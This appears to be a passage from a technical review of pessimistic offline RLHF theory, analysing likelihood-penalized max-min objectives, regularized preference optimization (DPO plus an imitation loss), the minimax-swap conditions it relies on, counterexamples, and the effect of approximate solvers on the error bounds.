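The part with C² comes from underestimating the target, and it grows with η. The part with 1/(ηN), which I will call the slack, comes from noise in the likelihood and shrinks as η grows. Liu and colleagues choose η = √(24·log(M/δ)/N)/κ′ and β = 1/√N, which turns the bound into

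[ (√6/4)·κ′·(C² + 1)·√log(M/δ) + KL(π_t ‖ π_ref) ] / √N.

So the relaxation keeps the 1/√N rate and still only needs the data to cover the target policy. The bound holds for all target policies at once, as FREEHAND's does.

The KL term can be large for language models. If a target policy always returns the same 100-token response, and π_ref gives each token a 50% chance, the divergence is about 69. With 10,000 comparisons, that adds 0.69 to the bound. A smaller β reduces this addition, and this part of the theory allows β to be zero.

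The published proof uses H² ≥ TV², where TV is the difference between the two preference probabilities, but the correct inequality is H² ≥ TV²/2. For probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, H² is about 0.020 and TV² is 0.040. Correcting this changes ηκ′²C²/8 to ηκ′²C²/4 and, at the same η, C² + 1 to 2C² + 1. The rate stays the same. With η readjusted, the main part of the bound is √2 times the published one, so a given accuracy takes about twice as many comparisons.

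Liu and colleagues also extend the result to new prompts. If no prompt is more than B times as frequent in use as in training, the gap to the optimal policy is at most B times as large. The bound holds because the optimal policy is at least as good as the learned one on every prompt, so no prompt contributes a negative gap. To check the condition, they plot text embeddings of training and benchmark prompts in two dimensions and find that they overlap. But the embeddings have 1,536 dimensions, so overlap in a two-dimensional plot is weak evidence that the largest frequency ratio is small.

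### The price of not knowing C

FREEHAND's bound is proportional to C, and this one to C² + 1. If C were known, one could divide the prescribed η by C. The underestimate and the slack would then be equal, and C² + 1 would become 2C. The price of not knowing C is therefore a factor of

(C² + 1)/(2C).

This factor is 1 when C = 1, 2.6 when C = 5, and 5.05 when C = 10. At a 1/√N rate, making up for it takes about 7 times as many comparisons at C = 5 and 26 times as many at C = 10.

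One can't compute C from the data, because its definition involves the true reward, but a rough guess would still be useful. If η is off from its best value by a factor of t in either direction, the main part of the bound grows by a factor of (t + 1/t)/2, so being off by a factor of 3 multiplies it by about 1.67.

For long responses, the penalized bound can be much weaker than FREEHAND's. In the earlier 100-token case, the probability ratio C_tr was about 14,000, so C can be as large as 118 if the reward class is unrestricted. The factor is then 59, which means roughly 3,500 times as much data for the same guarantee. In such cases FREEHAND's bound grows as √C_tr, while the penalized bound grows as C_tr.

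FREEHAND doesn't need to know C because its confidence set puts the same cap on every function's error on the data, whichever policy is under evaluation. Multiplying the cap by C gives the bound. A penalty instead adds a fixed amount to the objective for each unit of extra loss. When C is large, a small error on the data can lower the target's value a lot, so the minimum moves further from the best fit. The error D at which the bound is attained is proportional to C, and multiplying it by C gives a bound proportional to C². The differing implied radii in the table reflect the same effect.

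Linear rewards show the squaring directly. Let H_L be the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss at the best fit θ̂, and let u(π) be the policy's average features minus the baseline's, as before. Approximating the loss by a parabola gives

V(π) = u(π)·θ̂ − √(2ζ/N)·√( u(π)ᵀH_L⁻¹u(π) ) for the confidence set, and

V(π) = u(π)·θ̂ − (η/2)·u(π)ᵀH_L⁻¹u(π) for the penalty, leaving out the KL term.

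The confidence set subtracts a multiple of the standard error of the policy's estimated value, while the penalty subtracts a multiple of the variance, which is the square of that standard error. The penalty therefore subtracts less than the confidence set for well-covered policies and more for badly covered ones. No single η makes the two agree for policies with different standard errors.

The η in the bound also has to shrink as 1/√N. If someone tunes η on a small dataset and keeps it for a larger one, the term ηκ′²C²/8 does not shrink. This harms the learned policy, not just the bound. Suppose annotators prefer a to b 55% of the time. In the example with η = 0.094, the learned policy returns a only about 53% of the time, no matter how many comparisons there are, because mixing a and b gives the best penalized value.

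Keeping w or α fixed causes the opposite problem. Since α = ηN, a fixed α makes η shrink as 1/N, which is too fast, and the slack 3·log(M/δ)/α never shrinks. Following the theorem means increasing α as √N and decreasing w as 1/√N. A coefficient reported as a constant can therefore mean different things depending on whether the code sums or averages the loss.

### How much of the exponential factor comes from the proof

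The constant κ′ = (1 + e^(r_max))² is larger than FREEHAND's κ. Both papers need the smallest slope of the logistic curve between −r_max and r_max. The slope at z is σ(z)·(1 − σ(z)), and it is smallest at either end of the range, where it equals

1/( (1 + e^(r_max))·(1 + e^(−r_max)) ) = 1/κ.

Liu and colleagues bound the factors σ(z) and 1 − σ(z) separately. The first is smallest at z = −r_max and the second at z = r_max, so the product of their minima is smaller than the sigmoid's slope anywhere on [−r_max, r_max]. The ratio κ′/κ is exactly e^(r_max). For r_max = 3, κ′ is about 445 and κ is about 22.

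The rest of the proof also works with κ. Using κ removes one factor of e^(r_max) from the main part of the bound and a factor of e^(2·r_max), about 400 for r_max = 3, from the amount of data required. Both methods then depend on the slope constant in the same way, so the penalty did not cause this part of the apparent loss.

It also changes the recommended η, since κ′ appears in its formula. In the three-response example with δ = 0.05, the published formula gives η ≈ 0.006, and the same formula with κ gives about 0.13. Setting η to 0.094 reproduced ζ = 2. The looser constant would make the method about 20 times less pessimistic than the proof allows, and bring it closer to the range where one lucky label can decide the outcome.

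Neither version gives a useful bound for that example at N = 100. Without the KL term and with always-a as the target, the bound is about 311 with κ′ and 15 with κ, although no gap can exceed 3. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.5 would take about 87 million comparisons with κ′ and 160,000 with κ. Correcting the Hellinger step roughly doubles both. I would use these results to understand how error scales, not to choose a sample size.

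The theorem's value of η, which includes the factor 1/κ′, yields the stated bound. The paper's appendix also states η without this factor, which would replace κ′(C² + 1) with κ′²C² + 1 and so square the exponential factor.

### When η is too large

With an exact confidence set, the guarantee against the baseline holds even when the radius is too large. A likelihood penalty preserves a weaker form of this robustness.

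The baseline's value relative to itself is zero under every reward function, so the inner minimum for the baseline is at r̂, where the penalty is zero. This gives V(π_base) = −β·KL(π_base ‖ π_ref). The learned policy maximizes V and so scores at least as high. Its score can exceed its true value by at most (L(r*) − L(r̂))/η, and with probability at least 1 − δ the total log-likelihood of r* is within log(M/δ) of the best. For a finite class, putting these together gives

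J(π̂) ≥ J(π_base) − log(M/δ)/(ηN) − β·KL(π_base ‖ π_ref).

For an infinite class the same holds with a larger constant in front of the logarithm.

The guarantee for exact max-min optimization had no subtracted terms. With the likelihood penalty, the learned policy can be worse than the baseline, but the possible shortfall shrinks as η grows. Setting η ten times too high makes this shortfall ten times smaller. It also makes the C² term ten times larger, which weakens the bound against other targets but not against the baseline, where C is zero. Even with a constant η, which does not give convergence to a better target, the possible shortfall against the baseline shrinks as 1/N. Using π_ref as the baseline also removes the KL term.

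C and κ do not appear in this inequality. They matter only if one sets η by the theorem's formula, which puts κ into the slack.

Too much pessimism also has a different effect under a penalty, which moves the learned policy toward the baseline gradually and keeps part of the improvement. In the three-response example, any confidence set with ζ above 11 yields the baseline. The corresponding threshold for the penalty is η = 0.23, where the worst-case gap for always returning a reaches zero. Above it, the best policy returns a with probability 0.23/η and b otherwise, so it returns a half the time at η = 0.46 and a tenth of the time at η = 2.3.

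With the penalty, the guarantee also weakens more gradually when there is too little pessimism, which is a practical advantage for someone who has to guess the coefficient. FREEHAND's proof can fail entirely if ζ is slightly too small. If the coefficient η is half of what it should be, the slack doubles, but the inequality still holds.

### Linear rewards and ordinary offline reinforcement learning

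Mei and colleagues independently arrived at nearly the same objective. They fix a calibration policy and consider only reward functions that average zero under it, which has the same effect as subtracting a baseline. They choose the reward function that minimizes the total loss plus α times the value of the best policy for that reward. This reverses the order of the minimum and the maximum, but with linear rewards the order makes no difference because the loss is convex. They describe Liu and colleagues' method as corresponding to one choice of calibration policy.

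Their guarantees cover linear rewards, and they state that these match the rates of methods that estimate uncertainty explicitly. For offline comparisons with linear rewards, the method of Zhu and colleagues sets that standard, at 1/√N. The general bound above leads to the same rate. For linear rewards log M is of order d, up to logarithmic factors, and Zhan and colleagues show that C is at most √(u(π_t)ᵀΣ⁻¹u(π_t)) if one measures coverage on the sample. The penalized bound is then of order

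κ·√d·( u(π_t)ᵀΣ⁻¹u(π_t) + 1 )/√N,

where the explicit ellipsoid has the square root of u(π_t)ᵀΣ⁻¹u(π_t) in the same place. So an untuned α pays for coverage twice here as well, even though the rate in N is the same.

Ordinary offline reinforcement learning had both forms of pessimism earlier. The learner there works with value functions, which predict the total reward that follows an action. Xie, Cheng and colleagues, in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), keep all value functions with a small Bellman error for a given policy. A value function has a small Bellman error if its prediction at each step roughly equals the reward at that step plus its discounted prediction for the next. They return the policy with the highest worst-case value at the starting state. With n samples, and leaving out terms for an imperfect function class, its gap to the optimal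 policy is of order

( V_max/(1 − γ) )·√( C₂·log(|F||Π|/δ)/n ).

V_max bounds the value functions, γ is the discount factor, and |F| and |Π| count the candidate value functions and policies. The coverage coefficient C₂ is a ratio of squared errors for the optimal policy alone, so √C₂ corresponds to C. Like FREEHAND, this exact method attains a 1/√n rate, depends linearly on coverage, and can be run without knowing C₂.

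The exact method also takes too much computation to run, so Xie and colleagues give a practical version that combines a Lagrangian penalty with soft policy iteration, which gradually shifts the policy towards actions of high estimated value. Each step needs only a routine that minimizes a regularized loss over value functions. They describe its guarantees as slightly worse than those of the exact method. *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2022) belongs to the same family and subtracts the value of a reference policy, as FREEHAND does. According to Zhan and colleagues, the subtraction in that paper serves a robustness result and is unrelated to comparisons.

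A penalty does not have to slow the rate. The likelihood noise in the RLHF bound is of order 1/N, so η can be of order 1/√N, and both parts of the bound then shrink as 1/√N. In the exact method of Xie and colleagues, the threshold on the Bellman error is also of order 1/n when the function class is perfect, so the same balance seems possible there if the penalized problem could be solved exactly. Soft policy iteration adds an optimization error.

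A less careful proof can also give a slower rate. Suppose it used only the fact that no reward function can underestimate the target's advantage by more than 2·r_max. The worst reward function for the target could then have a loss up to 2η·r_max above that of r*, and its error on the data could be of order κ√(η·r_max). The bound would combine a term of order √η with a slack of order 1/(ηN). The best η would be of order N^(−2/3), giving a rate of N^(−1/3), so halving the error would take eight times the data. Liu and colleagues avoid this by bounding the underestimate by C·D, so a reward function with a small error on the data can underestimate the advantage only by a small amount. The algorithm is the same under either proof, but the proof with the slower rate would lead to a smaller choice of η.

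## Turning the max-min problem into a single training loss

Training on the penalized objective still requires both the language model and a second network, which is trained to find the worst-case reward function for that model. Liu and colleagues remove the second network by reversing the order of the maximum and the minimum. The problem then reduces to the DPO loss plus an imitation loss, which they call regularized preference optimization (RPO). The algebra is exact, but the guarantee still holds after the reversal only under conditions that a neural network may not meet.

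### The derivation

Write the penalized objective as

φ(π, r) = η·( E_π[r(x, a)] − E_π_base[r(x, a)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref) ) + L(r).

The method with the proven bound returns the policy that maximizes the minimum of φ over r. The derivation starts by replacing this max-min problem with

min over r in R of max over π of φ(π, r).

The min-max value is never below the max-min value, because the policy can now depend on the reward function. The two are equal under a minimax theorem that Ky Fan published in 1953. It needs φ to be concave in π, which always holds here: expected reward is linear in the response probabilities, and −KL is concave. It also needs φ to be continuous in r, and it puts two conditions on the reward class. R must be compact (roughly, closed and bounded, so that a minimum exists), and φ must be convex-like on R. That means that for any r₁ and r₂ in R and any weight t between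 0 and 1, R contains an r₃ with

φ(π, r₃) ≤ t·φ(π, r₁) + (1 − t)·φ(π, r₂) for every policy π.

Next comes the inner maximum. For a fixed r, the best policy π_r is the closed-form one that DPO starts from, and its expected reward minus the KL penalty is β·E[log Z_r(x)], where Z_r(x) is its normalizing constant. This step needs β to be above zero. It also needs the maximum to run over all policies that use only responses π_ref can produce. What remains is a minimization over reward functions:

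min over r in R of { η·( β·E[log Z_r(x)] − E_π_base[r(x, a)] ) + L(r) }.

Now substitute the reward that the policy implies, r(x, a) = β·log[π_r(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)] + β·log Z_r(x). The log Z terms cancel inside the brackets, and they cancel in L because it contains only reward differences. Dropping a constant that does not depend on the policy leaves

L_RPO(π) = ηβ·E_π_base[−log π(a|x)] + L_DPO(π).

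The first term is the supervised fine-tuning loss on baseline responses. If these are the chosen responses in the data, the DPO loss already uses their log-probabilities, so this term requires no additional computation.

The DPO gradient always raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, and β only changes how strongly it does so for each example. The imitation term adds a gradient in a different direction, which raises the probability of the baseline responses at the expense of all others. In the earlier single-comparison example, DPO could end up returning the unseen response c half the time, but the RPO loss is minimized by always returning a.

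The choice of baseline affects how pessimistic the loss is. Take the 100 comparisons in which annotators chose a 73 times and b 27 times, let π_ref give a and b equal probability, and use the chosen responses as the baseline. Setting the derivative of the RPO loss to zero gives

σ(g) = 0.73 − η·(π(a) − 0.73)

for the implied reward gap g between a and b. The imitation term lowers the gap only as far as the policy returns a more often than annotators chose it. With η = 0.094 and β = 0.1, the gap is about 0.87, compared with 0.56 for always returning a when the baseline always returns b.

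### From the loss back to the guarantee

Equal values do not yet show that the policy from the loss solves the original problem. That is the content of Theorem 5.6 in the RPO paper. Let π̂ be a max-min policy and r̂ the reward function that solves the min-max problem. If the swap holds, then

max over π of φ(π, r̂) = min over r of φ(π̂, r) ≤ φ(π̂, r̂) ≤ max over π of φ(π, r̂).

Both ends of the chain of inequalities are equal, so every inequality in it is an equality, and π̂ is optimal for r̂. The KL term makes the optimal policy unique on every prompt that can occur, so π̂ = π_r̂, the policy obtained by minimizing the RPO loss.

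A second reason for β to be positive is that it makes the optimal policy for a given reward function unique. Suppose β is zero, two responses have rewards t and 1 − t for an unknown t between 0 and 1, and the baseline is a third response with reward 0. The worst case is t = 1/2, where every mixture of the first two responses has an expected reward of 1/2. Only the even mixture guarantees 1/2 for every t, but minimizing over reward functions would not identify it.

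Corollary 5.7 shows that the bound for the penalized objective also holds for RPO. With the same η and β, the gap to any covered target shrinks as 1/√N, with the same factors multiplying 1/√N. The result applies only to the exact minimizer, not to a training run that stops elsewhere.

The prescribed η and β both shrink as 1/√N, so the weight ηβ on the imitation loss shrinks as 1/N. If the DPO loss is summed over comparisons instead of averaged, the corresponding weight does not depend on N.

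### Linear rewards and neural networks

The swap is valid for linear rewards θ·φ(x, a) with θ in a closed, bounded, convex set, because averaging two reward functions gives another one in the class, the value terms are linear in θ, and the likelihood loss is convex. It is also valid when R contains every assignment of rewards between 0 and r_max to a finite list of responses. Liu and colleagues also name classes of Lipschitz functions, whose rate of change is bounded.

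The functions that a fixed neural network can represent usually do not form a convex class. For example, a network with one hidden ReLU unit, which outputs zero for negative inputs and the input itself otherwise, can represent a reward that rises only to the right of zero in a single feature z, or one that rises only to the left. The average of these two rewards is V-shaped, and the network cannot represent it because every function it can represent is monotone in z. This rules out the simplest way of proving that the swap holds, but the swap may still hold because convex-like is a slightly weaker condition than convex.

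For a language model trained with the RPO loss, R consists of the reward functions β·log(π/π_ref) that its architecture can express. The average of two such functions corresponds to a policy proportional to √(π₁·π₂). Convexity therefore requires the architecture to be able to represent the normalized geometric mean, over whole responses, of any two language models it can represent. The next-token probabilities of that mean depend on a sum over all possible continuations, and there is no obvious reason why a network of the same size could compute them. A large network might come close, but Theorem 5.6 has no version for classes that are only approximately convex.

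| Condition | Needed for | Linear rewards | One fixed neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| R is compact | Swap | Holds for a closed, bounded set of θ | Holds if the weights have bounds |
| φ is convex-like on R | Swap | Holds if the set of θ is convex | Unproven; convexity usually fails |
| β is above zero | Closed form and uniqueness | Free choice | Free choice |
| The maximum runs over all policies | Closed form | Holds | Holds if the network defines R and places no separate limit on π |
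| r̂ is an exact minimizer | Theorem 5.6 | Convex problem | Training may stop elsewhere |
| Rewards lie between 0 and r_max | Rate | Easy to impose | Standard training does not enforce it |

### Two reward functions are enough to break the swap

Suppose there is one prompt with four responses, s, d, u and v. Response s is decent and d is poor. Annotators only compare s with d, so u and v never appear in the data. The class R contains two reward functions, r₁ and r₂, that agree on s and d but differ on u and v. The true reward is r₁, the baseline always returns s, and β is 0.1.

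| Response | r₁ (true) | r₂ | π_ref | Max-min policy | RPO policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.925 | 0.258 |
| d | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| u | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.035 | 0.000 |
| v | 0 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.039 | 0.741 |
| True expected reward | | | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.16 |

The max-min policy mostly returns s, because s is worth 0.6 either way while u and v might each be worth nothing. RPO can choose only π_r₁ or π_r₂, which have the same DPO loss on any dataset of this kind. The imitation loss is lower for π_r₂, which returns s 26% of the time, compared with 11% for π_r₁. RPO therefore selects π_r₂ for every positive η and every N, and the learned policy mostly returns v, which is worthless.

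The learned policy ends up far below the baseline's 0.6, so it loses even the protection against doing much worse than the baseline. More data makes the result worse if β is set to 1/√N, as in the theorem. β then falls from 0.1 at N = 100 to 0.01 at N = 10,000, where the learned policy returns v almost every time.

Adding all weighted averages of r₁ and r₂ to the class fixes this. The min-max solution is then 0.468·r₁ + 0.532·r₂, which gives rewards of about 0.47 to u and 0.48 to v. The best policy for this reward function is exactly the max-min policy in the table. Neither r₁ nor r₂ rates both u and v below s.

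Two weaker guarantees remain without the swap. Let G be the min-max value minus the max-min value, divided by η. For any policy π, φ(π, r̂) falls short of its maximum by ηβ·KL(π ‖ π_r̂). The max-min policy π̂ can fall short by at most ηG, so KL(π̂ ‖ π_r̂) ≤ G/β. By Pinsker's inequality, which bounds differences in probability by the KL divergence, this gives

J(π̂) − J(π_r̂) ≤ r_max·√(G/(2β)).

In the example, G is 0.128, so the bound is 0.80. The actual loss is 0.44. With β = 1/√N, this bound keeps the 1/√N rate only if G shrinks at least as fast as N^(−3/2). Computing G for a neural network would require solving the max-min problem that RPO was meant to avoid.

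The other guarantee holds for any reward class but requires full coverage. If the data cover only the best policy for r*, r̂ predicts the comparisons well and its reward error on the data still shrinks as 1/√N, but r̂ may now overestimate the learned policy. Plain DPO also depends on the coverage of all policies, which *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) contrasts with its own single-policy bound. That bound is for finitely many prompts and responses, a setting in which RPO's convexity condition also holds if R contains every bounded reward table.

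### The published objection

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) make the main criticism of DPO plus imitation in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*. They argue that its single-policy guarantees rest on convexity conditions that do not hold in practice for large language models. Their criticism covers the guarantee that Cen, Mei and colleagues prove for linear rewards in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*. Huang, Zhan and colleagues also use two reward functions in their proof that the condition matters.

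On one prompt, a common response a₀ is worth 1/2. One of two rare responses is worth 1 and the other 0, and which is which depends on the reward function. (A second prompt handles large values of β.) The reference policy, which generates the data, gives each rare response a probability of 1/(2N). The probability that neither rare response appears in the N comparisons is at least 6%, and about 13.5% for large N.

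The two reward functions then fit the data equally well and tie on the RPO loss. If the tie is broken in favor of the wrong one, the learned policy is at least 1/16 worse than always returning a₀ whenever β ≤ 1/(2·log N). The prescribed β = 1/√N meets this condition once there are about 75 comparisons. For larger β, the gap between the two policies is at least of order 1/log N. In both cases a₀ is well covered, since always returning it only doubles the probability it has under the reference policy.

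The result depends on breaking the tie adversarially, but this is not a serious weakness. In the table's example, r₂ has a slightly lower maximum than r₁, so there is no tie and RPO picks the wrong function every time.

A more important limitation is that the counterexample uses a class of two functions, which is very different from the set of rewards a large network can express. It shows that no proof can cover all non-convex classes, but not that RPO fails for language models. Huang and colleagues do not measure how far any real network is from satisfying the convex-like condition. Liu and colleagues list that condition as an assumption in the December 2024 version of their paper, so the disagreement is about whether the theorem applies to the models people train, not whether it is correct.

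Huang and colleagues find it surprising that an online method with the sign of the imitation term reversed needs no convexity. The reason seems to be that reversing the sign makes the method optimistic, so it searches for the reward function that gives the best policy the highest value. Both searches are then maximizations, and the order of two maximizations never changes the result.

### Baseline samples and the range of implied rewards

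The theorem uses the exact expectation over baseline responses, while the code averages over the N chosen responses in the data. This costs little if the rewards are bounded. For a class of M functions, the average is with high probability within

e = r_max·√( log(2M/δ)/(2N) )

of the expectation for every r in R at once. The change is linear in r, so it does not affect the swap for a convex class, and it adds at most 2e to the bound. With r_max = 3, N = 10,000 and log(2M/δ) = 10, that is about 0.13. The rate stays at 1/√N.

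Using chosen responses as the baseline also changes what the data must cover, because the coverage coefficient now compares the target with responses that annotators preferred. Liu and colleagues argue that it is enough for the chosen responses to cover the target, provided both responses in a pair have a reasonable chance of winning. Each position in a pair then holds the chosen response often enough.

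The range of the implied reward is a harder problem. The proof assumes that every reward lies between 0 and r_max, but the RPO loss does not keep β·log(π/π_ref) within such a range. If a trained policy gives each token in a 100-token response half the probability that the reference policy does, the log ratio is −69, and with β = 0.1 the implied reward is −6.9. A range of 6.9 makes the slope constant κ about 1,000, compared with 22 for a range of 3.

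If the policy is unrestricted, the minimizer in the example with 100 comparisons of a and b sets π(c) = 0 for the unseen response c, because any probability on c raises the imitation loss and leaves the DPO loss unchanged. The implied reward of c is then minus infinity. This is a sensible way to treat an unseen response, but the theorem gives no finite bound for any class that contains this reward function.

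One could clip the implied rewards, as developers often do with an explicit reward model, but Huang and colleagues warn that this may exclude the policy that corresponds to r*, because the implied reward equals the true reward only up to an unknown normalization term that varies by prompt. Their warning concerns their own method, which uses a different formula for the implied reward, but the same unknown term appears in RPO. Restricting the differences in implied reward between pairs of responses avoids this term but requires checking all pairs. *LatentCP-DPO* (2026), a later pessimistic variant of DPO, also assumes that the comparison scores of every policy in its class stay within a bounded domain.

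### Corrupted labels and long answers

*Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) extends RPO in two ways. To allow for bad labels, it adds an unknown shift ξ to the reward gap in each comparison and fits the shifts along with the policy, with a penalty of λ per unit of shift. To discourage long answers, it subtracts ω times the number of tokens from the reward when choosing the policy.

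Their objective is a min-max problem from the outset, so its equivalence to a single loss needs no swap. The error bound does need one, and Theorem 1 accordingly assumes that R is convex. It also keeps realizability, rewards between 0 and r_max, and coverage of a single policy, the one that maximizes true reward minus the length and KL penalties. The theorem bounds the gap in that penalized reward by

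(C² + 1)·(3 + e^(r_max))·√( (‖ξ*‖₁ + 5·log(M/δ))/N ),

where ‖ξ*‖₁ is the total size of the true shifts and M the covering number of R. The squared coverage coefficient is still there. The exponential factor is better than in Liu and colleagues' bound: for r_max = 3 it is about 23, where theirs is 445. This is close to κ itself, which supports the view that the larger constant came from the proof and not from the method.

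The bound keeps its 1/√N rate, up to logarithmic factors, if the total corruption ‖ξ*‖₁ grows no faster than log N. If a fixed share of labels is corrupted by a fixed amount, ‖ξ*‖₁ grows in proportion to N and the bound stops shrinking. Like Corollary 5.7, the theorem applies to the exact expectation over baseline responses, but the practical algorithm uses the chosen responses instead.

Chen and colleagues remark that their formulation admits any parameterized policy class, because one can define R as the set of rewards that the policies imply. This is true of the loss, but the error bound also requires that set to be convex and bounded, so the requirement about geometric means applies again.

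The theorem also gives little information about the noise correction, because its assumptions force every fitted shift to be zero. It requires λ to be at least σ(r_max), and the method fits a non-zero shift only when the reward gap between the chosen and rejected responses is below log(1/λ − 1). For such λ, this threshold is −r_max or lower, and no pair of rewards between 0 and r_max has a gap that small. The theorem therefore bounds the error of the uncorrected loss on corrupted labels. The experiment uses λ = 0.7, which switches the correction on for gaps below −0.85 but is outside the theorem's range unless r_max is at most 0.85.

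The experiment compares versions of the method by how often GPT-4 prefers their answers to those of an earlier GPT-4 model, after adjusting for length. The version with all three components wins 7.61% of the time, plain DPO 6.29%, and pessimism alone, which is RPO, 5.50%. Differences of one or two percentage points on one dataset and one benchmark are weak evidence about whether the imitation term helps or hurts.

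## Solving the inner minimization only approximately

The bounds so far assume an exact minimum over reward functions. With a neural reward model, training stops at a function that is bad for the policy but may not be the worst one. Depending on the objective, the resulting error can be almost zero or larger than the bound itself.

### What a solver error costs

Let V(π) be the true worst-case value of a policy and V̂(π) the value that the solver reports. If the solver returns a reward function that really is in the confidence set, the reported value can only be too high. Call the excess ε(π). The learned policy π̂ now maximizes V̂, and splitting its gap to the target as before gives

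J(π_t) − J(π̂) ≤ J(π_t) − V(π_t) + ε(π̂).

So the guarantee loses at most ε(π̂), the error at the policy that training ends with.

However, the errors also affect which policy training selects. Maximizing V + ε favours policies with a large ε, just as maximizing a fitted reward favours responses whose reward the fit overestimates. In the three-response example with ζ = 2, the worst case is 0.56 for always returning a and −2.44 for always returning the unseen c. Suppose the solver starts from a best-fitting function that happens to give c a reward of 3 and b a reward of 0, lowers c to 1.5 and stops. Its estimate for always returning c is then 1.5, which is higher than 0.56. Training ends with always returning c, whose worst case the solver overestimates by 3.94, even if the solver is exact for every mixture of a and b.

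A solver that is accurate for most policies is therefore not enough. A useful check is to run a much longer search, from several starting points, at the final policy only. If this search finds a lower value than the solver did, ε(π̂) is at least the difference, but ε(π̂) may still be large even if the search finds no lower value. With linear rewards the inner problem is convex, and its dual gives a lower bound on the true minimum, so one can bound ε(π̂) from above.

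Errors in the earlier step of fitting r̂ are safer. If the fit stops with an average loss ε₁ above the minimum, a confidence set of radius ζ + N·ε₁ still contains r*. With 10,000 comparisons and ε₁ = 0.001, the radius grows by 10, roughly doubling the 9.9 given earlier for 1,000 candidate functions. But if ε₁ stays fixed as N grows, the bound levels off at order Cκ√ε₁.

### Errors in units of loss

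With a likelihood penalty, the solver minimizes the average loss plus η times the policy's value. An error ε in that objective is in units of loss, so it equals ε/η in units of reward. At η = 0.005, an error of 0.001 becomes 0.2 reward units.

An error of 0.001 is hard to see during training. When annotators prefer one response 73% of the time, the loss on a single comparison has a standard deviation of about 0.44 even under the correct reward. The average over a batch of 512 comparisons therefore fluctuates by about 0.02, which is twenty times the error.

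The theorem's η shrinks as 1/√N. To keep the 1/√N rate, ε/η must also shrink that fast, so ε has to be of order 1/N. A hundred times as much data calls for a hundred times the accuracy in the loss. Adding the solver error to the bound of Liu and colleagues gives

J(π_t) − J(π̂) ≤ ηκ′²C²/8 + [3·log(M/δ)/N + ε]/η + β·KL(π_t ‖ π_ref).

The error enters in the same place as the noise in the likelihood, so its effect is like that of a smaller dataset. The effective sample size N_eff satisfies

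1/N_eff = 1/N + ε/(3·log(M/δ)).

With log(M/δ) = 10 and ε = 0.001, 100,000 comparisons have an effective sample size of about 23,000, and no dataset has an effective size above 30,000. These figures assume that η is set for the smaller effective sample. If η is set for the full dataset, the loss is larger.

### Errors in the single training loss

The RPO loss is more sensitive. Suppose the minimax swap holds and training stops at a reward function r̃ whose loss is ε above the minimum. Let π̃ be the policy it implies and π̂ the exact max-min policy. With φ as the penalized objective from the derivation of RPO, the swap gives

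φ(π̂, r̃) ≥ min over r of φ(π̂, r) = min over r of max over π of φ(π, r) ≥ max over π of φ(π, r̃) − ε.

Under r̃, the policy π̂ also falls short of the best policy π̃ by exactly ηβ·KL(π̂ ‖ π̃). Therefore

KL(π̂ ‖ π̃) ≤ ε/(ηβ).

By Pinsker's inequality, the loss in true reward is at most r_max·√(ε/(2ηβ)). This bound shrinks as 1/√N if ε shrinks as ηβ/N, which is of order 1/N² with the theorem's η and β, or N^(−3/2) if β is fixed, as is usual in practice. At η = 0.005, β = 0.1 and r_max = 3, the bound is 0.1 when ε is about 0.000001.

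This is a sufficient condition, but a small example shows that the square-root dependence on the error can actually occur. Suppose two responses u and v never appear in a comparison, and the baseline and the reference policy each return them equally often. Then only the imitation loss, with weight ηβ = 0.0005, determines how often the learned policy returns each. The loss is smallest at 50% each, but a policy that returns u 79% of the time has a loss only 0.0001 higher. If u is really worth 0 and v is worth 3, that policy earns 0.64 where the baseline earns 1.5. An error of 0.0001 therefore lowers the policy's value by 0.86, while the same error in the separate inner minimization would have lowered it by at most 0.02.

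### Alternating updates and an absolute-error penalty

Some methods come with a theorem about a procedure that one could run in practice. They alternate between a reward step and a policy step instead of searching over all policies at once. Two examples are APPO, from Kang and Oh's *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), and Model-based Conservative Planning (MCP), from Wang and Zhou's *Toward Conservative Planning from Human-AI Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

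Both methods replace the likelihood penalty with a penalty on distance from the best fit. Let D₁(r, r̂) be the mean absolute difference between the reward gaps that r and r̂ assign to pairs of responses in the data. The estimate becomes

V(π) = min over r in R of ( E_π[r(x, a)] − E_π_base[r(x, a)] + λ·D₁(r, r̂) ).

Kang and Oh reject the plain likelihood difference L(r) − L(r̂) as a penalty because their game has no multiplier for it, and they conclude that it does not guarantee statistical efficiency. This agrees with the earlier bound, which converges only if η shrinks, because leaving out the multiplier amounts to setting η = 1 for every N.

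The absolute-error penalty works with a constant λ, and a short argument shows why. Let C₁ be the coverage coefficient computed with mean absolute errors in place of root-mean-square ones. Since r* is a candidate in the minimization, V overestimates the learned policy by at most λ·D₁(r*, r̂). A reward function r underestimates the target by at most C₁·D₁(r, r*), which the triangle inequality bounds by C₁·D₁(r, r̂) + C₁·D₁(r̂, r*). If λ is at least C₁, the penalty cancels the first part, and in total

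J(π_t) − J(π̂) ≤ (C₁ + λ)·D₁(r̂, r*).

The last factor is the error of the maximum likelihood fit, which is of order κ√(log(M/δ)/N). The rate is 1/√N with no shrinking coefficient. (Measuring D₁ on a finite sample adds an error of order r_max·√(log(M/δ)/N), with the same factors in front.)

C₁ is at least as large as C, and often much larger. If a reward function is wrong by 1 on 1% of the pairs in the data and correct elsewhere, its mean absolute error is 0.01 and its root-mean-square error is 0.1. For a target that produces only the pairs it gets wrong, C₁ is 100 and C is 10. FREEHAND's bound contains a factor of 10. The likelihood penalty's C² + 1 is 101 and the absolute-error penalty's factor is at least 200, so being linear in C₁ is no improvement over being quadratic in C.

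λ also limits which targets the method can compete with. In the three-response example with λ = 2, the worst case for always returning a is the best fit itself, a gap of 0.99. With λ = 0.5 the minimum jumps to the opposite end of the range, where b is worth 3 and a nothing, and V falls to −1.0. The method would then return the baseline.

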